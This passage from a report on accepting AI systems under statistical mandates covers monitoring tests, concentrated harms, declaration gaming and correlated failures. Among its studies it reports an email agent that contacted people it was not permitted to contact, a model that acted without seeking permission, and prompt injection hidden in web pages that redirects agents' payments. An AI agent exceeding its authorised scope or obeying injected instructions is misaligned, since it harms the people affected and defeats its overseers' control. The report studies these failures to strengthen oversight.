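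Much of a mandate often stays unwritten. According to *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026), teams that use AI agents to write code mostly leave the terms implicit in a prompt, the agent's access rights and their own review habits.

### Writing out an acceptance

deVadoss gives a formal definition of such a document, under the name "conformance claim". It has eight elements:

- The configuration is the frozen combination of model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits. A digest, which is a short code computed from all of these, identifies it, and any change produces a different code.
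- The declared mixture gives the share of each kind of task or condition that the system will meet.
- The failure threshold is the failure rate that the system must stay below under that mixture.
- The certification level is the highest chance that the initial audit passes a system that breaks the threshold.
- The monitoring level is the highest chance that monitoring raises a false alarm.
- The horizon is the number of tasks after which the claim expires.
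- The fallback is what takes over when the claim ends.
- The permissible policy class limits the rules by which the system may act.

For the lending system, the bank can treat each month as one task and a loss above $8m as a failure. It also has to add some terms, because the definition leaves out the people affected, counts every failure as equally harmful and relies on a single mixture. With some invented details, the full acceptance might read:

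> The bank accepts version 3.1 of the lending system, with its current prompts, approval threshold and credit data feed. The system may approve or refuse personal loans of up to $50,000 for at most 10,000 applicants a month, and must pass any other request to a loan officer. A cap on total lending keeps the loss in any month below $100m. The probability that the monthly loss exceeds $8m must be at most 5%. This limit applies to a mixture of 96% ordinary months and 4% recession months, and to any distribution within a total variation distance of 1% from it. In a test of 400 new simulated months, the loss exceeded $8m no more than eight times, which supports the limit with 97.5% confidence. The acceptance lasts 24 months, but ends sooner if the configuration changes or the monitoring test raises an alarm. The chance of a false alarm over the whole period is at most 5%. When the acceptance ends,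 loan officers decide all applications under the bank's previous rules.

The test allows eight exceedances instead of the earlier 11 because the 1% distance lowers the tolerance in the test from 5% to 4%.

### Why evidence does not carry over

Suppose the bank doubles the number of applicants to 20,000 a month. If every loss doubles too, the system loses $2m in 94% of months, $12m in 5% and $80m in 1%. It now exceeds $8m in 6% of months instead of 1% and breaks its budget, although the software and its error rate per loan have not changed.

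If the bank instead adds business loans, and these make up a fifth of applications, the earlier test doesn't cover them. deVadoss cites a general result that when a test misses a share ρ of the cases, the worst-case regret is at least ρ/2, however precise the test is elsewhere. Regret is the rate of extra failures compared with the best choice in hindsight, so the bank's worst case is at least 10 extra failures per 100 applications. On the untested loans, the system might always be right and the loan officers always wrong, or the reverse. The bank cannot tell which, and even if it chooses between them by tossing a coin, it will on average get half of these cases wrong.

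A few words in the prompt can also make a large difference. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, whose AI agent had to email quarterly updates to clients. Of the 415 contacts, only the 14 existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing were eligible. One version of the prompt included these conditions, while the other described the agent only as helping with "client communications and quarterly reporting". A simulated manager then sent six messages complaining about the low number of recipients, but never permitted the agent to contact anyone ineligible.

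With the conditions stated, the agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs and never reached more than 31 people. With the vague prompt, it did so in 13 of 15 runs, and in the worst run it emailed 220 people. (The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15 for the first prompt, but that figure comes from a milder test with three messages. It also claims that 94% of the 220 had no demonstrable consent, whereas the paper's own count of 131 is 60%. The higher figure fits the share who were ineligible for any reason.)

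In all 30 runs, under every prompt, the agent searched for a wider group than the firm had authorised. A firm that monitored only outgoing emails would have missed this whenever the agent did not go on to email that group.

Which condition the agent dropped also depended on the firm's records. In one dataset it ignored investor status and respected consent, and in another it ignored consent in all 15 runs. Voroshilov suggests that the agent drops whichever condition would add the most recipients if ignored. This does not quite fit the paper's figures, since ignoring consent would have added more people in the first dataset as well. Still, a test at one firm is weak evidence about another, even if both use the same model and prompt.

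Voroshilov presents the study as proof that the failure can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. The data is synthetic, and nearly all the runs used one DeepSeek model. Voroshilov scored the results alone and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

### Limits that a system can meet without adapting

In *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, 2026), the mandate had six rules that changed with the state of the market. Shares, for example, had to make up at least 40% of the portfolio in good times and at most 30% in a crisis. Yıldız and colleagues trained a system to divide money among ten funds, and rewarded it during training for choices that were likely to satisfy the rules. They then tested it on market data from January 2021 to May 2026 without correcting its choices.

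| Method | Days in breach | Crisis days in breach | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the mandate | 96–98% | 98–100% | 92–116% |
| Trained with a penalty for breaches | 33.4% | 56.5% | 58.7% |
| Trained on the mandate | 4.8% | 25.2% | 39.8% |
| Simple program that enforces the rules | 0% | 0% | 58.1% |

Judged by its average over five training runs, the system trained on the mandate would be acceptable to an institution that tolerated breaches on 5% of days. Yet the system broke the rules on a quarter of crisis days, when the rules presumably mattered most. That figure is uncertain because the test period had only 97 crisis days and the training runs differed widely. With a slightly weaker training signal, the system broke the rules on 15% of crisis days.

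The simple program never broke the rules and earned more than the system trained on the mandate. If an institution can check a rule before an action takes effect, it has little reason to settle for a statistical limit on breaches. Yıldız and colleagues agree that real portfolios need enforcement, and see their training method as a way to reduce how often enforcement is needed.

Yıldız and colleagues also loosened the rules in stages, so that the bands for different market states increasingly overlapped. Breaches fell from 4.8% of days to none, but the system almost stopped reacting to the market. The gap between its highest and lowest shareholding across market states shrank from 26 percentage points to one. A single portfolio now satisfied the rules in every market state, so the system no longer had to change its holdings to comply. They call this the "safe-harbor effect". Some of the improvement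 in compliance probably came from the looser rules themselves, since the share of possible portfolios allowed in a crisis rose from 6% to 44%.

Measuring compliance can't reveal the problem, because the system breaks no rule. An institution that wants its system to sell shares in a crisis has to write bands that require it to sell. Before training, the institution can check whether any single portfolio would satisfy all of them.

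### Three ways for acceptance to end

In deVadoss's definition, the fallback takes over when the horizon expires, when the configuration no longer matches its digest, or when monitoring raises an alarm. The configuration check is the easiest, because software can compare the digests before every decision. But this check cannot detect a change outside the system, such as a recession or a new kind of fraud, so the bank also needs monitoring.

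Expiry limits the damage from changes that monitoring misses. deVadoss's fifth study simulated 2,000 sequences of 2,000 tasks each. Halfway through, the failure rate rose from 2% to either 20% or 8%, both above the 5% threshold. The monitor detected the larger rise in every sequence, after an average of 55 tasks. It detected the smaller rise in only 45% of sequences, after an average of 490 tasks.

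Permission that lasts only while its conditions are met has precedent. deVadoss compares it to a standard US airworthiness certificate, which stays in effect only while the aircraft is maintained according to the rules.

### How a test can run continuously

A bank that checks its system every month cannot simply repeat an ordinary test. If it tests a fresh batch of results each month with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm over the 24 months. Pooling all the results to date does not solve the problem, because a conventional confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance (*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, 2026).

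A sequential test keeps its error rate valid by working like a series of bets. The bank starts with an imaginary $1 and bets every month that the lending system's loss will exceed $8m. It might multiply its money by 5 after an exceedance and by 0.79 after a month without one. These odds are fair if the chance of an exceedance is exactly 5%, because the average multiplier is then

0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.79 = 1.

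If the chance is lower, the bank loses money on average. It raises the alarm if its money ever reaches $20.

The probability of a false alarm is then at most 5%, however often the bank looks. To see why, suppose the bank stops betting once it has $20. If it reached that amount with a probability above 5%, its expected wealth would exceed 5% × $20 = $1, which is what it started with, but nobody can expect to gain from bets that are fair or worse. This bound is called Ville's inequality. Statisticians call the bank's wealth at any one time an e-value, and the whole sequence a test supermartingale. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses the same inequality for an alarm that can run after each step an AI agent takes.

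The bets can also be reversed to certify that a system is safe. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) gives an example in which 62 steps without an exceedance show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 10%. A test with a fixed number of runs needs only 29. The sequential test would also need 29 with the largest possible stake, but a single exceedance would then permanently reduce the evidence to zero. Trakas and colleagues stress that such a certificate applies to the risk at some point in the past, so they add a buffer in case the risk rises later.

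A test with a valid error rate can still be slow. Suppose a recession begins and, as in the earlier example, a quarter of recession months have a $40m loss. Two such months in a row would turn the bank's $1 into $25 and set off the alarm. But the alarm would take at least 13 months on average, and the bank could expect about three $40m losses by then. A good record lengthens the delay. After a year without an exceedance, the $1 would have shrunk to about 6 cents, and the average delay would be at least 25 months, longer than the acceptance lasts.

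*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) avoids much of this problem by dividing the starting money among bets that begin at different times, so that early successes do not hide a later failure. The bank can also monitor something more frequent than monthly losses, such as missed first payments, but these may rise because of the economy even if the model has not become worse. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a test for credit models that takes the number of defaults each month as given and checks only whether they are spread among the loans as the model predicted.

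False alarms also trade off against missed failures. In *CURA* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, a sequential alarm went off in 9.7% of successful runs, just within its 10% limit, but it gave early warning of fewer failures than an alarm with a fixed threshold did.

The 5% guarantee also requires the chance of an exceedance to be at most 5% in every month, given everything that happened before. In a long recession that chance is 25%, so the alarm may go off even though the system still meets its budget across the declared mixture. The bank has to decide beforehand whether such an alarm should end the acceptance. If not, it can use a test like the one in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026), which limits the chance of a false alarm under every process in a stated uncertainty set. An alarm is then evidence that the actual process is no longer in the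 set.

All these alarms leave the system running until there is strong evidence against it. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) reverses the burden of proof. Its controller checks a small random sample of recent cases, calculates an upper bound on the current error rate, and lets the system continue only while that bound is within the limit. Otherwise the system hands over its work, and the controller can retrain it or restore an earlier version. The paper reports almost no violations of the limit, with moderate overhead, in tests on two image datasets and an artificial data stream.

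This approach is closer to the original acceptance rule, which also requires positive evidence that the system is within its limit. But it depends on learning the correct answers fairly soon, which is difficult with loans. Retraining also changes the configuration, so under deVadoss's definition the new version needs its own audit before it can replace the fallback.

### What withdrawal costs

The fallback can also fail, and it may cost more to run. In deVadoss's fifth study, it fails in 1% of tasks and adds a fixed cost to each one. If the system's failure rate has risen to p, withdrawing the system lowers the failure rate by p − 1%. Withdrawal therefore reduces the total loss only if the added cost per task is less than (p − 1%) times the cost of a failure. If a failure costs $1,000 and p is 20%, the added cost must be below $190 per task.

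The table compares a system that runs throughout with one that hands over to the fallback after an alarm. All losses are in units of one failure.

| New failure rate | Added cost of fallback per task | Failures: keep / withdraw | Total loss: keep / withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.15 | 219.9 / 40.6 | 219.9 / 182.2 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 219.9 / 40.6 | 219.9 / 229.4 |
| 8% | 0.06 | 100.2 / 84.1 | 100.2 / 97.9 |
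| 8% | 0.08 | 100.2 / 84.1 | 100.2 / 102.5 |

Anyone who counted only failures would prefer withdrawal in all four rows, but in the second and fourth, withdrawal increases the total loss. deVadoss proves that a measure based only on failures will never rank withdrawal below continued use, however large the loss from the fallback. The simulation treats that loss as known. In a bank, it would include loan officers' time and the harm to customers who wait longer for a decision.

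This result conflicts with the principle that savings cannot make up for a broken limit. In the last row, the system fails in 8% of tasks against a threshold of 5%, yet keeping it is cheaper than withdrawing it. A bank that treats the threshold as a hard limit has to withdraw the system and accept the extra cost. It should therefore estimate that cost before it accepts the system, while it can still improve the fallback or reconsider the threshold. It should also test the fallback against the same limits, since loan officers might exceed $8m in monthly losses more often than the system does. If the bank has dismissed most of its loan officers in the meantime, it will have too few to run the fallback.

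### Can a general-purpose system have a precise mandate?

A general-purpose AI agent may receive requests that nobody listed in advance, so a mandate that covers most of what makes the agent useful might be too imprecise to test.

A mandate applies to one use of a model, so a bank can accept the same model for personal loans under one mandate and for answering customers' emails under another. The drawback is that evidence does not carry over between mandates, so each use needs its own test. Testing twenty uses with 400 runs each would take 8,000 runs, and all of them would have to be repeated for every new version of the model.

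A mandate can also define the permitted actions precisely while leaving the range of requests open. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) calls the set of permitted actions a "delegation envelope". The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks permission at its boundary, and either hands the matter over or does nothing when an action falls outside. Institutions already delegate this way when they approve a rule instead of each decision. When it is uncertain whether an action is permitted, the agent may proceed only if the probability that it is permitted meets a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. A bank might require 90% for a routine reminder and 99.9% for a payment.

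This works only if the agent can recognise the boundary. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model went ahead with tasks in internal tests without asking users for permission. Building the boundary into the agent's tools is safer. In Voroshilov's simulation, one control made the search tool refuse any query that went beyond eligible contacts. When Voroshilov combined it with a clearly stated purpose, a log and a check before each email, the agent emailed no ineligible people in 15 runs.

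Tools can enforce a boundary only for actions that software can recognise, such as payments or database searches. They are much less help with bad advice, because the assistant is allowed to send messages and the harm is in their content. For an assistant that answers any question, an institution may also have no credible mixture of requests to test. Without one, it can still test particular uses and block particular actions, but it has no basis for claiming the assistant meets a percentile budget across everything people might ask.

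## How can a system pass and still do harm?

A system can satisfy every term of its mandate and still do serious harm. Losses beyond the percentile can grow very large without breaking the limit. Harm can fall mostly on a small group. Developers can describe the system's work as easier than it is, or apply repeatedly until they pass. If many institutions use the same system, they can suffer losses at the same time.

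### Harm concentrated in a small group

An overall failure rate is an average over everyone the system deals with, so a small group can have a much higher rate without changing the total much. In deVadoss's fourth study, a group that makes up 1% of cases has a failure rate of 15%, and all other cases have a rate of 2%. The overall rate is

0.01 × 15% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.13%,

which is well below the threshold of 5%. The table shows how likely this system is to pass an ordinary audit, and how many randomly chosen cases a guarantee for the group would take.

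| Group's share of cases | Passes 400-case audit | Passes 1,600-case audit | Cases needed for a group guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.9% | almost 100% | 31,200 |
| 5% | 62.8% | 99.8% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 33.0% | 91.0% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 1,560 |

A larger audit makes the problem worse because it measures the average more precisely, and the average is within the limit. By the same arithmetic, every case in a group that makes up 3% of the total could fail, and the overall failure rate would still be only 4.9%. These figures describe an imaginary system.

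The last column is based on the 312 cases from the group that deVadoss requires for an 80% chance of passing a group whose true failure rate is 2%. If one case in a hundred comes from the group, a random sample has to be a hundred times larger to include that many. An ordinary audit of 400 cases would include about four from the group, which provide almost no evidence about it. Even with no failures, it would take 72 cases from the group to show with 97.5% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%.

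Testers who know which group to check can sample it directly and examine only 312 cases. This is easy in a simulator, but real members of a rare group may be hard to find. *ProxyGuard* (2026) estimates that collecting 500 records from a group that makes up 2% of the population may require screening about 25,000.

They also have to choose the groups before the test. Covering many groups at once adds relatively few cases to each, since with 20 groups a perfect record has to cover 131 cases per group instead of 72. But the test won't reveal poor outcomes in a group that nobody thought of, such as self-employed applicants who recently moved house. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes audits that search for badly served groups as results come in. However, if the auditor has to generate the cases instead of drawing them from real users, the group it finds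 may be rarer among real users than the auditor intended.

British police forces use a facial recognition system whose errors are concentrated in this way. An official test measured how often its searches of a national database wrongly suggested a match. At one setting, the rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. If 90% of searches were for white subjects and 5% for each of the other two groups, the overall rate would be about 0.5%, which sounds harmless.

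UK police chiefs had earlier raised the threshold at which facial recognition software reports a possible match, which significantly reduced the bias. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. The loss of useful leads was presumably smaller, because some of the missing matches would have been wrong. Measuring each group separately does little good if the results stay inside the institution. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data-protection regulator, complained that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and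 the police.

### What separate limits cost

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of concealment within the individual actions of AI agents. An agent acts by making a tool call, which is a structured request with fields such as the recipient, the account number and the text of an email. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or an email so that the agent pays the wrong account. Untrusted outside text may reasonably influence the body of an email, but it should never determine the recipient. The study's software estimates how strongly such text influenced each field and blocks any field where the estimate is too high.

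The fields that say where an action goes, called target fields, made up about 12% of all fields. If all the violations occur there, a 1% limit across all fields allows a rate of

1% / 0.12 = 8%

in the target fields. To guarantee 1% for them with a single pooled limit, an institution would have to lower that limit to 0.12% and block many harmless fields.

Rahman and colleagues replayed recorded runs of six language models under attack, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, aiming to keep violations in the target fields to 1%. When all fields shared one blocking threshold, up to 21.2% of target fields were violations, depending on the model and on how the method weighted the fields. With a separate threshold for each type of field, the rate was between 0.0% and 0.3%. In a second set of tests, a pooled limit of 10% kept the overall violation rate to 2.9% but let through every attacked target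 field.

The separate limits made the agents much less useful. The table gives averages over the six models, using a score that an institution could calculate in practice.

| | No defence | Pooled limit | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 39.7% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | 35.1% | 27.4% | 9.9% |
| Tasks completed if flagged values are replaced | 35.1% | 35.0% | 25.2% |
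| Harmless fields blocked or changed | 0% | 16.4% | 30.6% |

Where a trusted source exists, replacing a suspicious value with one from that source recovers much of the loss. The table also overstates the loss from separating the limits itself, because the separate limits were lower, at 1% or 2% compared with 10% for the pooled limit. The models did not run again after a field was blocked, so the figures leave out any tasks that an agent would have completed another way.

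Separate limits also need enough data for each type of field. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in the data used to set each threshold, but guaranteeing a 1% limit with 95% confidence takes about 300 examples. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with the other high-risk fields, which brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. If credentials made up 5% of that pool, a 1% limit on the pool could hide a 20% rate for credentials.

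### A rate with the wrong denominator

A system can also meet a limit across all cases while the harm is concentrated in a small group of them. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, attackers targeted 85% to 94% of the target fields, so the violation rate was close to the share of attacks that got through. Attacks are likely to be much rarer in ordinary use. If attackers targeted only 1% of these fields, a system that let every attack through would still meet a 1% limit. To learn how well the system resists attacks, an institution has to measure the violation rate among attacked fields alone.

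Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, show how large this difference can be in real medical data. Most alarms for one dangerous heart rhythm are false, and their system silences those it considers safe to ignore. They set a limit on the share of silenced alarms that were genuine. With a limit of 10%, the system passed in all 15 runs, and on new data 6.8% of the silenced alarms were genuine. But because it silenced so many alarms, it silenced 16% of the genuine ones (690 of 4,323).

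For a patient with a dangerous heart rhythm, the 16% is what matters. With a limit of 5%, the system silenced 2.4% of genuine alarms, partly because no setting passed in four of the 15 runs, so it silenced nothing in those runs. Syed and Yasaei advise readers to judge the system at the 5% limit for this reason. A hospital could also directly limit the share of genuine alarms that the system silences.

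### A favourable description of the work

Under the definition of a conformance claim, the developer declares how often the system will meet each kind of case, and auditors draw test cases in those proportions. Suppose a system fails in 2% of easy cases and 12% of hard ones, and 40% of its real cases are hard. Its true failure rate is 6%, above the 5% threshold. If the developer declares that only 10% of cases are hard, the failure rate in the test falls to 3%, and the system's chance of passing the 400-case audit rises from 0.2% to 46%, even though the auditors make no mistakes.

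deVadoss's first study simulates 500 artificial settings with eight kinds of cases each. With no penalty for a false declaration, honesty was the developer's best choice in only 2.4% of settings. Among the settings where the true failure rate broke the threshold, the average chance of passing was 45.7%, compared with 0.2% under honest declarations.

The proposed remedy is to compare the declaration with the cases that the system actually meets, and to charge the developer by a scoring rule, like those for ranking forecasts, so that an honest declaration has the lowest expected penalty. deVadoss uses a quadratic rule, for which a false declaration raises the expected penalty by the sum of the squared errors in the declared shares. In the example, the extra penalty is

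(0.4 − 0.1)² + (0.6 − 0.9)² = 0.18,

multiplied by a weight that the regulator chooses.

Squaring the penalty deters large lies, but a small one can still gain the developer more than it costs. Suppose acceptance is worth $1m, and each percentage point by which the developer understates the share of hard cases raises the chance of passing by three percentage points. Understating the share by δ then brings an expected gain of $3m × δ and, with a penalty weight of $10m, costs $10m × 2δ². The developer profits most at δ = 7.5%, which gains $225,000 and costs $112,500. Doubling the weight halves the most profitable understatement, but no finite weight reduces it to zero.

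The regulator can still limit the damage. Since hard cases fail ten percentage points more often than easy ones, understating their share by 7.5 percentage points lowers the reported failure rate by only 0.75 points. The study found the same pattern.

| Penalty weight (acceptance is worth 1) | Honest declarations | Chance of passing when the true rate is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 45.7% |
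| 2 | 62.2% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 91.4% | 0.2% |

At a weight of 10, about one declaration in eight was still false, but the lies no longer noticeably increased the number of bad systems accepted. Making honesty the best choice in every setting would have taken a weight of 939.

This rule also penalizes an honest developer, because no single case matches the declared proportions. With 40% hard cases, an honest developer's expected penalty is 0.48 times the weight, or 4.8 times the value of acceptance at a weight of 10. The regulator would have to refund a fixed sum, or no developer would seek acceptance. The regulator also needs records of the cases the system actually meets. Even then, the rule may penalize a developer whose declaration was honest when it was made, for example if a recession brings in harder cases or the system's own decisions change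 who applies.

If a system behaves better during testing than in use, the test's error guarantee no longer holds, so auditors should draw their cases from real use.

### Applying until the system passes

A developer whose system fails can change something minor and apply again. As when a developer submits many candidates at once, every attempt adds another chance of wrongful acceptance. deVadoss's third study compares three ways to ration the permitted error:

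- With a fixed level, each application gets the same 5% chance of wrongful acceptance.
- With halving, the first application gets 2.5%, the next 1.25% and so on, so the chances never add up to more than 5%.
- With α-investing, the regulator treats permitted error like money. Each test spends some of it, an acceptance earns some back, and a run of refusals uses it up.

The study simulates 5,000 sequences of 24 applications. In the table, 70% of the submitted systems have a 2% failure rate and should pass, and the other 30% have a rate of exactly 5% and should not.

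| Schedule | What it controls | Good systems accepted | At least one wrongful acceptance | Wrongful share of acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | Each test separately | 93.8% | 23.1% | 1.6% |
| Halving | Chance of any wrongful acceptance | 21.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| α-investing | Wrongful share of acceptances | 92.1% | 33.8% | 2.7% |

(The last column uses a slightly adjusted share, which is the quantity that α-investing keeps below 5%.)

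Halving is safe, but it soon rejects nearly every system. By the 24th application, a system can pass only if it has no failures in 400 cases, and a good system has a 0.03% chance of doing that. Halving makes sense where a single wrongful acceptance could be disastrous and a firm has little reason to apply often.

Surprisingly, the fixed level did better than α-investing on all three measures. Its weakness would show if most submissions were bad. A firm that submitted only failing systems would still have a 5% chance of acceptance each time, and every acceptance would be wrongful. Under α-investing, it would run out of permitted error. deVadoss did not simulate such a firm. In another version of the simulation, where the bad systems failed in 8% of cases, almost none were accepted under any schedule, so the choice of schedule matters mainly for borderline systems.

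Syed and Yasaei's alarm data shows how strict correction for multiple attempts can make it harder to pass. They tested 885 settings of their system and corrected for all of them. On separate data, only one of 15 runs passed at the 5% limit. When they first used other data to choose which settings to test, eight passed. A firm that must share one error allowance among all its attempts therefore has good reason to submit fewer and better candidates.

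### Making bad applications unprofitable

A regulator could also try to get providers of bad systems to stay out of the market by choice. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheme in which a provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks one of several licences. Each licence ties the provider's revenue, up to a cap, to the system's performance.

In the simplest licensing scheme, a provider receives a licence if its system passes a test. Suppose the licence is worth $100m and a non-compliant system has at most a 5% chance of passing. The provider of such a system can expect at most $5m from applying, so a $5m fee removes any reason to apply. If the fee were only $1m, the provider could gain up to $4m on average with the same test. A compliant system with a 55% chance of passing is still worth submitting at the $5m fee, because its provider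 can expect $55m. Charging the fee for every attempt also removes the profit from repeated applications.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind can ensure that every non-compliant provider stays out and every compliant one enters if and only if the set of non-compliant outcome distributions is closed and convex. Convex means that a mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. The set must be convex because the expected revenue from a mixture is the average of the expected revenues from its parts, so if two systems can't earn back the fee, a provider that switches between them at random can't either. Closed means, roughly, that borderline cases are non-compliant, so a system that exceeds its limit in exactly 5% of months has to count as failing.

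With that adjustment, a single percentile budget satisfies the condition, because a mixture of two systems with exceedance rates of at least 5% also has a rate of at least 5%. A limit on the tail average also satisfies it, because a mixture's tail average is at least as high as the average of the two systems' tail averages.

Licensing individual systems usually can't reproduce the effect of a list of several limits, because a combination of systems can comply even when each system alone does not. Suppose system A exceeds a limit on credit losses in 8% of months and never exceeds a limit on data exposure, while system B exceeds the data limit in 8% of months and never exceeds the credit limit. If the tolerance for each limit is 5%, neither system complies. A provider that uses each system in a random half of the months exceeds each limit in only 4% of months, so the combination complies. But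 any set of licences that excludes A and B also excludes the combination.

Separate limits for each group of people are the natural remedy for concentrated harm, but they raise the same problem. The regulator can prohibit all mixtures of non-compliant systems, but this also excludes some that comply. It can instead limit a weighted average across groups, but then a good result for one group can again offset a bad result for another. The institution needs neither option if it tests each limit and refuses any system that fails. The theorem restricts only what fees and licences can achieve by themselves.

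The scheme also assumes that providers know how their systems will perform and care about expected profit. An overconfident provider would enter with a bad system, and a provider willing to lose money to gain market share might do the same. The regulator must control what a provider earns, which is a much greater power than approving or refusing a system.

The experiments are small demonstrations in which no company risked any money. In one, models had to tell land birds from water birds in photographs. A model that relied on the background could not earn back its 15-unit fee, while a more robust model reached the revenue cap of 250. The regulator had built its set of prohibited behaviour around the first model, so the result shows that the method can work when the regulator already knows what a bad system looks like.

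### When every copy fails at once

Suppose 20 banks each accept a lending system that has a 5% chance of a $10m loss in any month and otherwise loses nothing. Each bank tolerates a 5% chance of such a loss, so all of them comply. The distribution of the banks' total loss depends on whether their systems fail independently or are identical copies that always fail together.

| Total monthly loss of 20 banks | Independent failures | Identical failures |
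|---|---|---|
| Average | $10m | $10m |
| 95th percentile | $30m | $0 |
| 99th percentile | $40m | $200m |
| Tail average (worst 5%) | $34m | $200m |

No individual bank can tell from its own results which of the two cases it is in. The identical systems look safer when judged by the 95th percentile of the total, as with the single large loan earlier.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the cases in between. If N systems have the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average result is

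(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

Adding more systems reduces the variation that comes from independent failures, but not the variation that comes from correlation. If the correlation between any two banks' exceedances is only 0.1, the share of banks over their limit in a month has a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points with 20 banks and still 6.9 points with 1,000. If the exceedances were independent, the standard deviation would fall from 4.9 points to 0.7.

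Models that share errors are also less able to catch each other's mistakes, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that their agreement can make a wrong answer look reliable.

Buying models from different companies may not help much either. Ross and colleagues gave 64 trading scenarios to seven language models and compared their decisions after accounting for the gap between price and true value. More capable models made more similar decisions, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. This evidence is thin, since all 21 pairwise comparisons come from the same seven models. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

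Similar behaviour is not always harmful. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced random traders, because the models all corrected errors in the same direction. When every model read the same false commentary, pricing errors grew to five to seven times their size with random traders alone. The commentary included an instruction to trade on a lower estimate of value, so the experiment partly measures how readily the models follow a shared instruction. Real markets have many assets and traders who adapt, which could make the effect larger or smaller.

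Correlation also determines how refusals are spread among applicants. If 20 banks each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants and their systems are identical, every bank refuses the same 5%. If the systems are independent, 64% of good applicants are wrongly refused at least once, but almost none are refused everywhere. Many scholars object to shared algorithms for this reason, but Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that relying on one algorithm raises the risk of systematic exclusion. A comparison with fully independent decisions does overstate the effect of sharing an algorithm, since loan officers at different banks read the same credit files and may share the same prejudices.

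*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes a training method that limits how often several individually accurate models get the same case wrong. Competing firms have little incentive to adopt such a method, because each gains by using the most capable model available and the others bear part of the risk.

A regulator could instead limit the total loss across banks, much as the shared account described earlier does for one organisation's agents. It would need to run every bank's system through the same scenarios and add up the losses in each scenario, because the banks' separate test results do not show which failures coincide. It would also have to decide which banks must cut back when the total is too high, even though each is within its own limit.

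## Do current AI rules and company policies accept systems this way?

Most current AI rules require somebody to decide, before a system goes into use, that its remaining risk is acceptable, but very few specify how much risk is acceptable. The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to the distributional rule because it requires developers to test certain systems against probabilistic thresholds, though it lets the developers choose those thresholds.

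### The EU AI Act

The Act puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses whether individuals are creditworthy. It would therefore cover the lending system in the earlier examples if a bank used it in the EU. The main duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service.

Article 9, on risk management, requires that the residual risk be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole (European Commission, *Article 9*, text as of July 2026). This resembles setting a separate limit for each kind of loss plus a joint constraint on all of them. The article doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable, but providers assess their own compliance in most cases, so they make the first judgement.

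The same article requires providers to test a system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. A budget of $8m at the 95th percentile and a rule that at least 90% of loan decisions must be correct would both be such thresholds, although the second limits only an average. The article doesn't specify a percentile, tolerance, confidence level or number of test runs, but it does prevent a provider from choosing the threshold after seeing the results.

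Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout its life. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, explain that "accuracy" here means how well the system does its job, not the share of its predictions that are correct. They give the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. If two people in a thousand have melanoma, an app that tells everyone they are healthy is also 99.8% accurate.

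Providers must list and justify the metrics they used, and state the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. The group figures could reveal harm that an overall rate hides, but the Act sets no limit for any group. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also point out that a threshold depends on other choices, such as which metrics to use, how to balance them and what data to measure them on. A provider can meet a seemingly strict threshold by picking a lenient metric or easy test data.

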